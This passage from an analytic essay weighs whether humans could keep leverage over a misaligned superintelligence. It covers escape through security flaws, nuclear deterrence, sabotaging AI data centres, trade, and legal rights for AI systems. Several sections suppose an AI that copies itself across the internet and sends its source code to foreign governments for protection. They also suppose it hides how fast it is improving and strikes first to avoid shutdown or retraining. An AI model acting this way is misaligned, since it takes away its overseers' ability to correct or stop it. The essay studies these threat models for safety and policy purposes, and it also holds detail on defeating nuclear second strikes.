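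However, he argues that the premise doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence. To break out quickly, the AI would have to find a suitable flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do this would depend on how people had built the particular system. An AI that found a flaw in a power station's software couldn't exploit the flaw without a connection to the station.

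He is right about the logic. The premise is a version of premise 4, that a winning option exists and the AI could carry it out in time. It depends on facts about a particular building or network, and nobody can establish those by defining a word.

Defenders of the premise can reply that Luuk hasn't shown that any real system is free of such flaws, and that nobody could show it by testing, since testers look for the flaws they can think of. A system is also harder to protect when there are many possible routes into it. If it had 50 independent ways in, each with only a 2% chance of containing a usable flaw, at least one would be open about 64% of the time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking one essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that a claim about the overall risk must also account for other routes and for weaknesses that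 several safeguards share.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to external computer systems that their operators had thought were closed to them. The incident shows that developers can misjudge which channels they have sealed, even with agents far from superintelligent. But one failure doesn't establish that every barrier has a gap, or that a superintelligence would find it before people could stop it.

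The premise is most plausible for large computer networks, which contain millions of lines of code that no single person understands. It is much less plausible for very simple barriers, such as a switch that somebody has to turn by hand in a locked room, because they have few hidden properties. A designer can put such a switch between a complicated system and the actions that matter most. An AI would then have to influence the person who turns it, and that person would need a way to tell good requests from bad ones.

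## Nuclear retaliation and threats of sabotage

An AI that persuaded every gatekeeper would still face people who could hurt it. Nuclear weapons are the most destructive threat humans possess. They enter the formula for leverage through *c*, the AI's losses from a conflict, which give humans leverage even if the AI is sure to win.

Most writing on the subject concerns a country that has superintelligence and a nuclear-armed rival that doesn't. The country with superintelligence would already have armies, factories and satellites, so if it couldn't disarm its rival, an AI acting alone would probably find it even harder. But an AI may have no cities to lose, so a threat that deters a government might not deter an AI.

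### Second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. If enough of its weapons would survive, attacking it first would be suicidal.

Fearon, whose 1995 model was the starting point for the formula, explains why this matters so much in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). States once had to defeat an enemy's army before they could destroy its cities, so the larger and richer side usually won. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares the old contests to wrestling matches and nuclear crises to auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weak state that cares more about the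 outcome can outbid a strong one.

An attacker could try to defeat a second strike in three ways. It could destroy the weapons or their command network before launch, intercept the weapons in flight, or induce the other side's leaders not to use them.

### Destroying the weapons or their command

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described submarines as the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which they hide under bridges and netting and move at night or under cloud.

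AI could help an attacker find missile trucks and submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest, and computers are good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to spot a missile truck among them. Software could also combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to detect a submarine. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines fleets of radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving submarines, satellites whose lasers reach 200 metres below the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow whatever the satellites find.

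Many of the countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. An army can build dummy trucks, hang netting over roads and drive the real trucks faster. Fearon notes that if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, a country could move its missile submarines to a large lake such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them.

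The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. If it destroys each of *N* launchers with probability *q*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is *q*^*N*.

| Launchers | 95% chance of destroying each | 99% chance | 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 1 in 5 million | 5% | 74% |

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 launchers, three will survive on average. One of them might be a submarine, which can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

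Strategists disagree about whether such an attack would have failed. Most academic theorists think it would have, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal could devastate the United States. But American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. AI could make a first strike more tempting to a government that thinks this way, even if it didn't make the strike safe.

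Nobody could rehearse the attack either, so Fearon doesn't see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance that all of its thousands of steps would work. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no computer could solve the problem of combining all the sensor data. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, but he and Lalwani doubt that a president would risk the country on an AI's claim to have found every weapon.

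The table assumes that the launchers fail independently, which favours the defender, because one flaw in the command network might disable hundreds of them at once. The American network has more than 150 parts, including airborne command posts and satellites that look for the heat of missile launches, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground. To counter hacking, Fearon proposes separating these systems more rigorously from outside networks and using random code tables printed on paper. But the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) describes how the United States is replacing old analogue equipment in its network with digital systems. Digital systems can also be kept off the internet, but they give an attacker more software to search for flaws.

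Silencing the network would delay retaliation, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored contact. Some countries have also planned for losing their leaders. A British submarine commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack appeared to have destroyed the country's leadership.

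### Intercepting the retaliation

A missile is easiest to hit while its engine is burning, before it releases warheads and decoys. That phase lasts only a few minutes, so interceptors must already be in orbit overhead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on how AI might overcome nuclear deterrence, says it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

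A rough calculation gives a similar number. If an interceptor has two minutes to reach the missile and flies at 4 kilometres a second, it can cover a circle 480 kilometres in radius, or about 720,000 square kilometres. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so covering it would take about 700 interceptors, or perhaps twice as many allowing for overlaps and gaps. Nearly all of them would be too far from any given launch to reach the missile in time.

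Better technology could quickly reduce the number of interceptors needed. The area an interceptor covers grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the speed would cut that number to a quarter. But each interceptor can destroy only one missile, so ten missiles launched together from the same place would require about 16,000 of the slower interceptors.

Pimpale accepts that such defences have always been too expensive but argues that AI could make them cheap. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million per missile, building more interceptors would make sense.

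This example is too favourable to defence. It requires prices to fall a hundredfold, but the article forecasts a fall of one order of magnitude, which would make the interceptor and the missile cost the same. (A longer version of the argument, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, refers to "orders of magnitude".) The example also assumes one interceptor per missile. If each extra missile in a cluster requires another 1,600 interceptors in orbit, stopping a $1 million missile costs $160 million, even at $100,000 per interceptor.

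Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale finds from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, that research and administration make up between about half and 70% of their spending. If AI did all of this for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove 70% to 80% of production costs, which include welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale argues that AI could do some of this, because most of the price of parts also pays for engineering. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. So costs might fall tenfold, but only if AI transformed the whole supply chain.

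The attacker's interceptors would only have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. That helps the attacker a great deal if those missiles are few and scattered. But 20,000 interceptors could stop only about 12 missiles launched together from one place, and a single American submarine can carry 20.

A defender could also retaliate without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

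Thousands of new satellites would take years to build and be visible to everyone, but software that located missile trucks using intelligence a country already held could arrive overnight and in secret. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than rivals adapt. If it does, windows of vulnerability can open, as one did to some extent between the 1960s and 1980s, when the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines. Someone who expects a superintelligence to develop within weeks should therefore worry more about what it could find in existing data than about what it could build.

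### Inducing leaders not to retaliate

A country can also lose its leverage without facing any demand serious enough to justify nuclear war. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A country with superintelligence could win many conflicts of this kind without attacking its rivals' home territory.

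The stronger side could also make a long series of small demands. If each one took a tenth of what its rival still had, the rival would be left with 35% of its original holdings after ten demands and 12% after twenty. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that a nuclear power with no AI industry, such as Russia, will decline in roughly this way until it becomes vulnerable to political collapse. This approach is dangerous for the stronger side because nobody knows how much a leader will tolerate. A leader might put up with a great deal and then react violently to a small insult.

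After a large attack, the AI might persuade leaders not to retaliate. In one respect this is easier than persuading a gatekeeper to open the box, because the argument for holding back is good. Retaliation wouldn't bring the dead back, and might provoke further attacks on the survivors. Deterrence depends on leaders retaliating even though it will no longer help them. But a leader whose cities have just been attacked may not be willing to listen, and the AI might have difficulty reaching that leader if the attack had cut communications.

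States can make retaliation less dependent on any one person's judgement. Goldstein and Salib suggest that states might give more officers the authority to launch, or build systems that launch automatically unless someone cancels the order at regular intervals. These measures would make the threat harder to remove, but would also make accidental nuclear war more likely.

Fearon imagines a critic who proposes one AI threat after another, and he answers each with a countermeasure. But when the critic suggests that the AI could brainwash or blackmail the leaders themselves, Fearon admits he isn't sure what anyone could do, though he considers persuasion of that strength fanciful. The measured effects of AI persuasion are much smaller, but they come from systems far below superintelligence.

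### Threats that nobody can describe

Nearly all these countermeasures are designed for methods that somebody has already thought of. Fearon responds to the objection that a superintelligence would use some other method. He argues that if we assume it has any power that physics allows, we can imagine endless threats and no protection against them, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research at once. He thinks it more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

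His objection that nobody can define what they can't conceive of is a good point about planning, because a government can't design a defence against a weapon it can't describe. But as Rendall and colleagues replied, using the example of viruses, it doesn't show that such a weapon is improbable. People who had never heard of viruses still knew that epidemics happened, and roughly how often, so they could judge the danger without understanding the cause. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences defeating nuclear arsenals, so we can't use the example to estimate how likely that is.

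The limits on prediction that Fearon lists are more useful than his objection, because they apply even to methods nobody has imagined. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, no opponent can know the choice until the order goes out, unless it can observe the coin. Fearon also thinks no AI can say for certain whether a particular war will break out in a particular year. These limits make a perfectly timed attack on hidden weapons much harder, but they don't rule out an attack that needs no such prediction, such as one that disabled every warhead wherever it was.

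Humans can't be certain that their nuclear weapons would remain usable against a state with superintelligence, but nobody has shown a reliable way to neutralise a large, well-hidden arsenal. Fearon says he has no considered view about AI systems that act for themselves.

### An opponent with no cities

A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the surviving 1% could rebuild. The essay's author agrees that an agent that cares mainly about the distant future and can restore itself from copies needs a smaller advantage to risk an attack. According to Rendall and colleagues, a superintelligence could easily spread such copies through the internet, as computer viruses spread today.

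In the formula, *c* is the AI's losses from war as a share of everything it stands to gain. If the AI cares equally about each of the next million years and a war delays its plans by 20 years, it loses 0.002% of what it wants. Such an AI would expect to lose a large share only if there were a substantial chance that it would never recover from the war.

A threat against a superintelligence would therefore have to target its ability to recover. Hunting down its copies is unpromising for the same reason that hunting down missile launchers is, because a small chance of missing each one adds up. If humans had a 99% chance of finding and erasing each of 300 independent copies, they would erase all of them only about 5% of the time.

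However, a copy in storage does nothing until someone runs it. A superintelligence would probably need large numbers of specialised chips, replacements when they failed, and a great deal of electricity. The chips and power supply are much harder to hide than a stored copy. Delaney says in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that AI computing is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. He adds that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage power grids and electronics across a continent and set AI development back by years.

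Chips and power therefore give humans something to threaten, at least at first. Suppose the AI has a 95% chance of winning a fight, but a 60% chance of never running again if humans destroy its hardware. If it is sure they would, a fight is worth 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38, to the AI, and humans can keep up to 0.62 even if they have no help to offer. If the AI had its own power stations and chip factories out of human reach, its chance of never recovering might fall to 2%. A fight would then be worth about 0.93, and humans could keep at most 0.07.

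These figures assume that humans would carry out the threat. Destroying the power grid would also shut down hospitals, water pumps and food distribution, so an AI might doubt that humans would do it. If the AI put the chance at only 50%, the 0.62 in the example would fall to about 0.34. Governments could make the threat more believable by preparing ways to shut down data centres without blacking out whole regions, but they would have to do this while people still controlled the switches.

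A threat also deters an AI only if the AI expects to do better by holding back than by acting. If it expects people to switch it off or retrain it no matter how it behaves, the threat of destruction gives it no reason to wait. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation in which humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI fears that humans will shut it down. Both might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

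The AI might also find protectors. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that it could send its source code to foreign governments, along with engineering instructions and an offer to help them dominate the world. Anyone who wanted to destroy the hardware would then have to attack the country that hosted it. If that country had nuclear weapons, the threat of nuclear retaliation would help protect the AI.

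### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Threatening the people who build a superintelligence avoids some of these difficulties, because they do have cities to lose. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose this kind of deterrence and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government should fear a rival that is close to superintelligence. The rival may lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody, or keep control and dominate everybody else. In either case the government has a reason to stop the project. It could secretly sabotage the AI's training or, in the extreme, bomb the data centres. Since each power knows that its rivals would do this, none dares to openly bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading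 AI powers already deter each other in this way.

One precedent cited for sabotage is that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The episode shows that governments consider such attacks, but it is poor evidence that they carry them out.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives each a probability:

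- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China will do enough damage to delay American AI development by at least six months (60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three guesses gives about 25%, but the result would be 51% if each were 80%, and about 13% if each were 50%. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, but notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

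The first claim depends on the strength of nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right, a country with superintelligence still couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival has less reason to start a dangerous campaign of sabotage. He himself concludes that there is little need for extreme measures to stop another country from developing superintelligence first. But the rival would still have the other reason for sabotage, which is that the leading country might lose control of its AI.

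Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they add that a government might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

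Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is also a weaker threat. If engineers can't tell whether a failed training run was an attack or a bug, their government learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. Delaney, drawing partly on a reply to the critics by Hendrycks and Khoja, suggests that a saboteur could start with cyberattacks and minor damage and escalate gradually. This would show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate. But the leading country could use that time to move its computers underground or spread them over many sites. Militarists might also gain influence if backing down looked weak.

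Another objection is that a state can't stop a project it can't see. Bombers and missiles leave traces that satellites can photograph, but a better algorithm doesn't. Delaney expects superintelligence to take months or years to develop, which would probably give rivals time to notice, though a sudden breakthrough could surprise them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent to rivals. Delaney's list of measures for supporters of MAIM includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that other countries can look in and, if necessary, attack. That conflicts with another part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, keeping terrorists and other rogue actors from stealing the most advanced AI models. Weaker security could also make it easier for a misaligned AI to escape.

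It is also unclear when a rival should act, because an AI project can grow a little each month without ever crossing a line as obvious as a nuclear explosion. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that no one would shoot. The comparison is less helpful for superintelligence, because a country that waits too long to stop one may not get another chance, whereas a country that waits too long to shoot down one drone can shoot down the next. Acting too early also risks a war over a project that would have come to nothing.

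Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to reduce the risk of escalation by agreeing in advance on which responses would follow which provocations, and by building data centres far from cities. An attack on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, though the target country might still treat it as an act of war. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that a limited strike could look like the start of a larger one.

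By 2026 some writers were paying more attention to what rivals might do if they merely feared a superintelligence. Pimpale expects a country that believes it is losing its deterrent to build more weapons, speed up launch decisions, and target its rival's AI and chip industries, even before anyone has built the systems it fears. He thinks sabotage can work only early, because once the lead is large enough the decisive AI systems will already exist. A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing used for military research, but a leading country has little reason to sign one if only its rival would gain.

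Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that if the winner of a race might lose control of the AI it builds, both the United States and China, whichever is ahead, have an interest in avoiding it. They recommend working together on AI safety, which might succeed even if attempts to limit AI development fail. Hendrycks and colleagues would have each country threaten the other's projects, but Rendall and colleagues would rather the two share what they learn about keeping AI under control.

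Early sabotage could prevent a superintelligence from being built, or at least delay it. Once the system had copied itself to computers elsewhere, bombing the original data centre would destroy only one copy and show the others what humans were prepared to do.

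## Trade and negotiated settlement with a misaligned superintelligence

Besides threatening to destroy what an AI needs, people could offer to supply it. In the formula for leverage, *g* is the value of that offer. Even with nothing to trade, humans might get a settlement from an AI that wanted to avoid a damaging fight. Several writers use one or both of these possibilities to argue that a misaligned superintelligence would rather make a deal than take everything.

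### Trading with someone who is better at everything

The usual reason to think that humans would still have something to sell is comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they give up to make another. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with hamburgers and cat videos.

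| | Energy to make one hamburger | Energy to make one cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The person gives up one hamburger for each video she makes, while the AI gives up four. Suppose they trade two hamburgers for each video. She spends 10,000 joules on a video and gets two hamburgers that would have taken her 20,000 joules to make. The AI spends 10 joules on two hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make. Any rate between one and four hamburgers per video would leave both better off.

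But the theory only shows that trading is better than being left alone. The AI could also rob her. It could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules she uses to make one, whereas trading saves it 10 joules, enough for half a video. Robbery is therefore worth a thousand times as much to the AI as trade. If losing the trade were the only consequence of failure, the AI would attempt robbery whenever its chance of success was better than one in a thousand. (The post gives a threshold of one in fifty thousand, which seems to leave out the lost trade.) Something else, such as a police force, has to deter the AI from robbing her.

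The gains from trade may also be too small to keep the person alive. The AI can make a video itself using 20 joules, so it would never give her more than 20 joules' worth of hamburgers for one. If she made 100 videos a day, she would get at most 2,000 joules of food, and a person needs about 10 million. She could live only if she had another source of food, such as a farm, and the AI might have its own uses for the land.

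How much the AI would want people's land depends on what it is short of. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it were short of computer chips, it would gain by hiring people to look after its servers, because robots would need chips to do that work and people wouldn't. If it were short of energy, it would gain more by seizing the world's power stations and letting humans "starve in the dark". They add that a shortage of chips could keep people employed however intelligent the AI became, since it would never run out of primes to look for.

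This is right as long as the shortage lasts. But making chips takes energy, materials and land, so an AI that could build its own chip factories would eventually be short of the same things people need.

### Thompson's model of an AI that can steal

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, allows from the start that an AI might steal. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The AI buys the zinc if governments can punish theft and punishing it costs them less than the theft would. Thompson then removes humanity's protections one at a time.

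In his first variation the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas. It can take everything, in which case people flee to a rival, or it can "skim" and leave enough that they stay. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later period, and *T* what it gets per period by skimming. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on next period's gains relative to this period's. Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI therefore skims if

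*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI skims as long as *δ* is at least 60/90, or about 0.67.

For this to work, people must be able to leave, and the rivals must take less than the local AI would and not collude with it. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needed less zinc or was more benevolent. People must also take much of their productive capacity with them. They can take their skills but not a zinc mine, so their departure would hardly hurt an AI that wanted the mine rather than their labor.

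Next, Thompson supposes that a single AI rules everyone and nobody can flee. If it takes everything, people lose their reason to produce, and its later income falls to *s* again. The same inequality determines when it would rather "tax" people and leave them enough to keep working. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a country gains from its prosperity. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might even limit its own powers so that people would invest more.

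Even if Thompson is right, people in this case have no leverage. They make no decisions in the model, while the AI sets the tax rate and leaves them something because that is profitable. The argument gives a patient AI a reason not to ruin people, but it is compatible with the strong conclusion that human leverage would collapse.

In the bleakest variation, the AI has only one chance to take anything and doesn't care what happens afterwards, but it can't steal what people haven't made yet. Thompson follows the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial Africa and has people produce only enough to live on. The AI can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later. The zinc is worth *E* to the AI, ignoring people is worth *I*, and *β* is how much the AI values a gain after the wait relative to the same gain now. The AI pays when *βE* is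 at least *I*. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 30, *β* must be at least 0.6.

People have leverage here because they can refuse to work, but only if they refuse together and the AI cannot force them. This version of the model leaves out the possibility that the AI threatens to kill anyone who stops mining. Thompson discusses slavery only in connection with the ruling AI, which he thinks would feed, educate and care for its slaves if that made them more productive.

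All three variations also assume that the AI has no better source of zinc than human workers. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI's processing power would have better uses than mining. But if the AI could run the seized mines with robots, it might get 45 per period instead of 10. Taxing people would still bring in 40 per period, while seizing the mines would bring in 100 at once and 45 per period after that. The AI would then seize the mines no matter how patient it was, because the inequality can never hold when *s* is as large as *T*. Patience would even make seizure more likely, since a patient AI is more willing to build robots that take years to return what was spent on them.

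Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires enforcement, exit and patience all to fail at once. But if the AI can replace human labour, that outcome can happen even when the AI is patient. A new technology might raise *s* from 10 to 45 without people noticing, and they would go on thinking their work protected them.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people own. He says it would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a by-product, for example through pollution, and that people could pay it to stop. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would have nothing to pay with, because the AI wants nothing they own.

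### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to change the law so that humans and AIs are both better off at peace. At present, a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it. If the system is misaligned, the company has good reason to do so, because a replacement that shares more of the company's goals is more valuable to it. The AI therefore expects to lose everything no matter how it behaves.

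They represent this situation with illustrative payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both kept the peace.

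Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They don't expect humans and AIs to sign a contract not to attack each other, because if an AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as one in which people give an AI computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 units to each side, and a surprise attack could win 5,000, then after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than it could have by attacking.

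An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it. Salib and Goldstein would not give it rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying, because these could make it much stronger or let it hide how strong it was.

Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace. A study of Indian cities found less religious conflict where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other in the past. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but the people in these studies didn't expect to be able to do without the other side's labour in a few years, as a misaligned superintelligence might.

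That expectation matters a great deal in the model. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. This is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each deal is worth *δ* times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *δ* is above 0.9994. With *δ* at 0.99, no number of deals is worth more than 300 in total.

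A small chance after each deal that trade will end for good reduces the value of future trade, just as discounting does. If the two sides traded once a day, a chance of about 20% a year that the AI would stop needing people would make attacking as attractive as trading. That figure is based on illustrative payoffs, so the real threshold could be much higher or lower.

The problem would be worse still if both sides knew when the AI would be able to replace human workers. Once fewer than 1,667 deals remained, the AI would gain more by attacking than by trading until that date. Humans who foresaw this would want to attack just before it did, and the AI would want to attack just before that, so neither could safely begin trading. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds.

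Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help, because granting rights to AI systems would signal that people meant to trade.

They propose the rights for AI systems of "moderate power" and set aside any system strong enough to reliably overpower humanity. They point out that some superintelligences might not be that strong, or might still gain from human labour. The strong conclusion, however, applies to a system that has a way to win. If people can't tell which kind of system they face, they can't tell whether the rights would protect them.

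### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI systems, thinks an AI with conflicting goals would be more likely to negotiate with people than to exterminate them, because war usually harms both sides more than a settlement would. He says rational parties fight mainly when they are uncertain about each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises, or want something they can't divide, and he sees no good reason to expect any of these conditions between humans and AI. He still sees a roughly 5% chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction if transformative AI arrives this century.

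Critics reply that an AI might negotiate and still offer very little. If humans have no help to offer, they can get at most a share of 1 − *p* + *c* of everything, where *p* is the AI's chance of winning a fight and *c* is its losses from fighting. If the AI were almost sure to win with few losses, this share might be 0.01%.

A share of 0.01% could make people rich if it included other planets and stars, but on today's Earth nearly everyone would starve. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8 billion people would need around 4% of the world's land. If the AI's economy doubled every year, after about 14 years 0.01% of it would be larger than today's whole economy. But people would have to survive until then, and an AI that wanted to expand quickly would be least willing to spare land and energy in those early years.

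Defenders of trade say that a difference in power doesn't prevent deals. People might gladly give mosquitoes stored blood in return for never being bitten, but the deal is impossible because mosquitoes, unlike people, can't make agreements. A weak party can therefore have something that a stronger one wants. But the AI would have to give people something every year, whereas it would use resources on extermination only once. With a discount factor *δ* of 0.99, one unit a year forever is worth 100 units today, so the AI would prefer extermination if it took fewer than 100 units. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a post introducing an academic paper by Goldstein, makes a similar comparison with ants, and says that working out how ants might negotiate with humans is only a small part of the ants' survival problem.

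Unlike Barnett, Goldstein (2025) argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between humans and AI. People struggle to measure what AI systems can do and to understand how they work internally, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. Goldstein is writing about AI with broadly human abilities, and these difficulties would presumably be greater with a superintelligence.

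### A secret advantage can prevent a deal

Suppose humans have no help to offer, so *g* is 0, and they put the AI's chance of winning a fight at 0.3. The AI knows of a strategy they have missed, and its real chance is 0.95. Humans will demand at least 0.7 minus their own losses from a fight. The AI will concede at most 0.05 plus its own losses. They can make a deal only if their combined losses would be at least 0.65, the difference between their two estimates of the AI's chance.

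If each side would lose 0.2 by fighting, humans insist on at least 0.5 and the AI offers no more than 0.25, so they fight. Had humans known the truth, they would have expected a fight to leave them with less than nothing and would have accepted any offer.

The AI would also be better off if humans knew the truth, but it might have trouble convincing them. Claiming to be strong would prove nothing, because a weak AI could make the same claim. If the AI described its strategy, humans might find a way to block it, and the AI's chance of winning could fall back to 0.3. If the strategy relied on causes that only the AI understood, humans might not believe the description. The AI could demonstrate an unrelated ability, such as proving theorems, but that would be weak evidence that it could defeat an army. An AI with several winning strategies could convince humans more easily, because it could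 reveal one and still have others.

Knowing that they might be missing something doesn't fully protect humans from this mistake. Suppose they know that the AI's chance of winning a fight is either 0.3 or 0.95, that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and that they can make only one demand. The weak AI would concede up to 0.8, and the strong one up to 0.15. If humans demand 0.15, they are sure to get it. If they demand 0.8, the weak AI concedes it, but the strong AI fights and leaves them with −0.05 on average.

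Humans do better on average by making the larger demand whenever they think there is more than about a 24% chance that the AI is weak. They could therefore sensibly make a demand that they expected to lead to war three times out of four. If their loss from war were 1 instead of 0.1, as it might be if the war killed everyone, they would need to be about 63% sure that the AI was weak. So even if we conclude only that humans can't be confident of their leverage, that is a reason to expect either a bad deal or a war.

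### Promises that are hard to keep

Even if each side knew exactly how strong the other was, they might fight because one of them was growing stronger. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 today and will be 0.95 next year, and a fight would lose each side 0.1 of what is at stake. If they fight now, humans can expect a share of 0.6 and the AI 0.2, so the AI would promise humans 0.65 forever and keep 0.35. But next year it would concede at most 0.15, and nothing would stop it from reopening the deal. Humans who see this coming will fight now, although both sides would have preferred the deal if the AI could have committed to it.

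The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's work on war to rival countries and argues that commitment problems in particular could lead to pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Power could shift much faster between humans and an AI, because a new technique might make the AI stronger overnight. An AI that expected humans to attack while they were still ahead would also have a reason to hide how quickly it was improving, which would make human estimates of its strength less accurate.

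An AI might intend to keep its word and still be unable to guarantee that it will. Its developers might retrain it, or it might build a more capable successor with somewhat different goals. The later system would then keep the earlier one's promise only if it cared about that promise.

People would also have trouble keeping promises to an AI. Suppose an AI admits that it is misaligned in return for a promise that nobody will alter it. Its developers now know what they want to fix, and the law lets them fix it. Salib and Goldstein consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, but they doubt that the AI could trust it. Such a right takes from people roughly what it gives to the AI, so people would always be tempted to withdraw it. They would be less tempted to withdraw the right to make contracts, because they would also lose the benefits of trading with the AI.

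### Proposals for making promises credible

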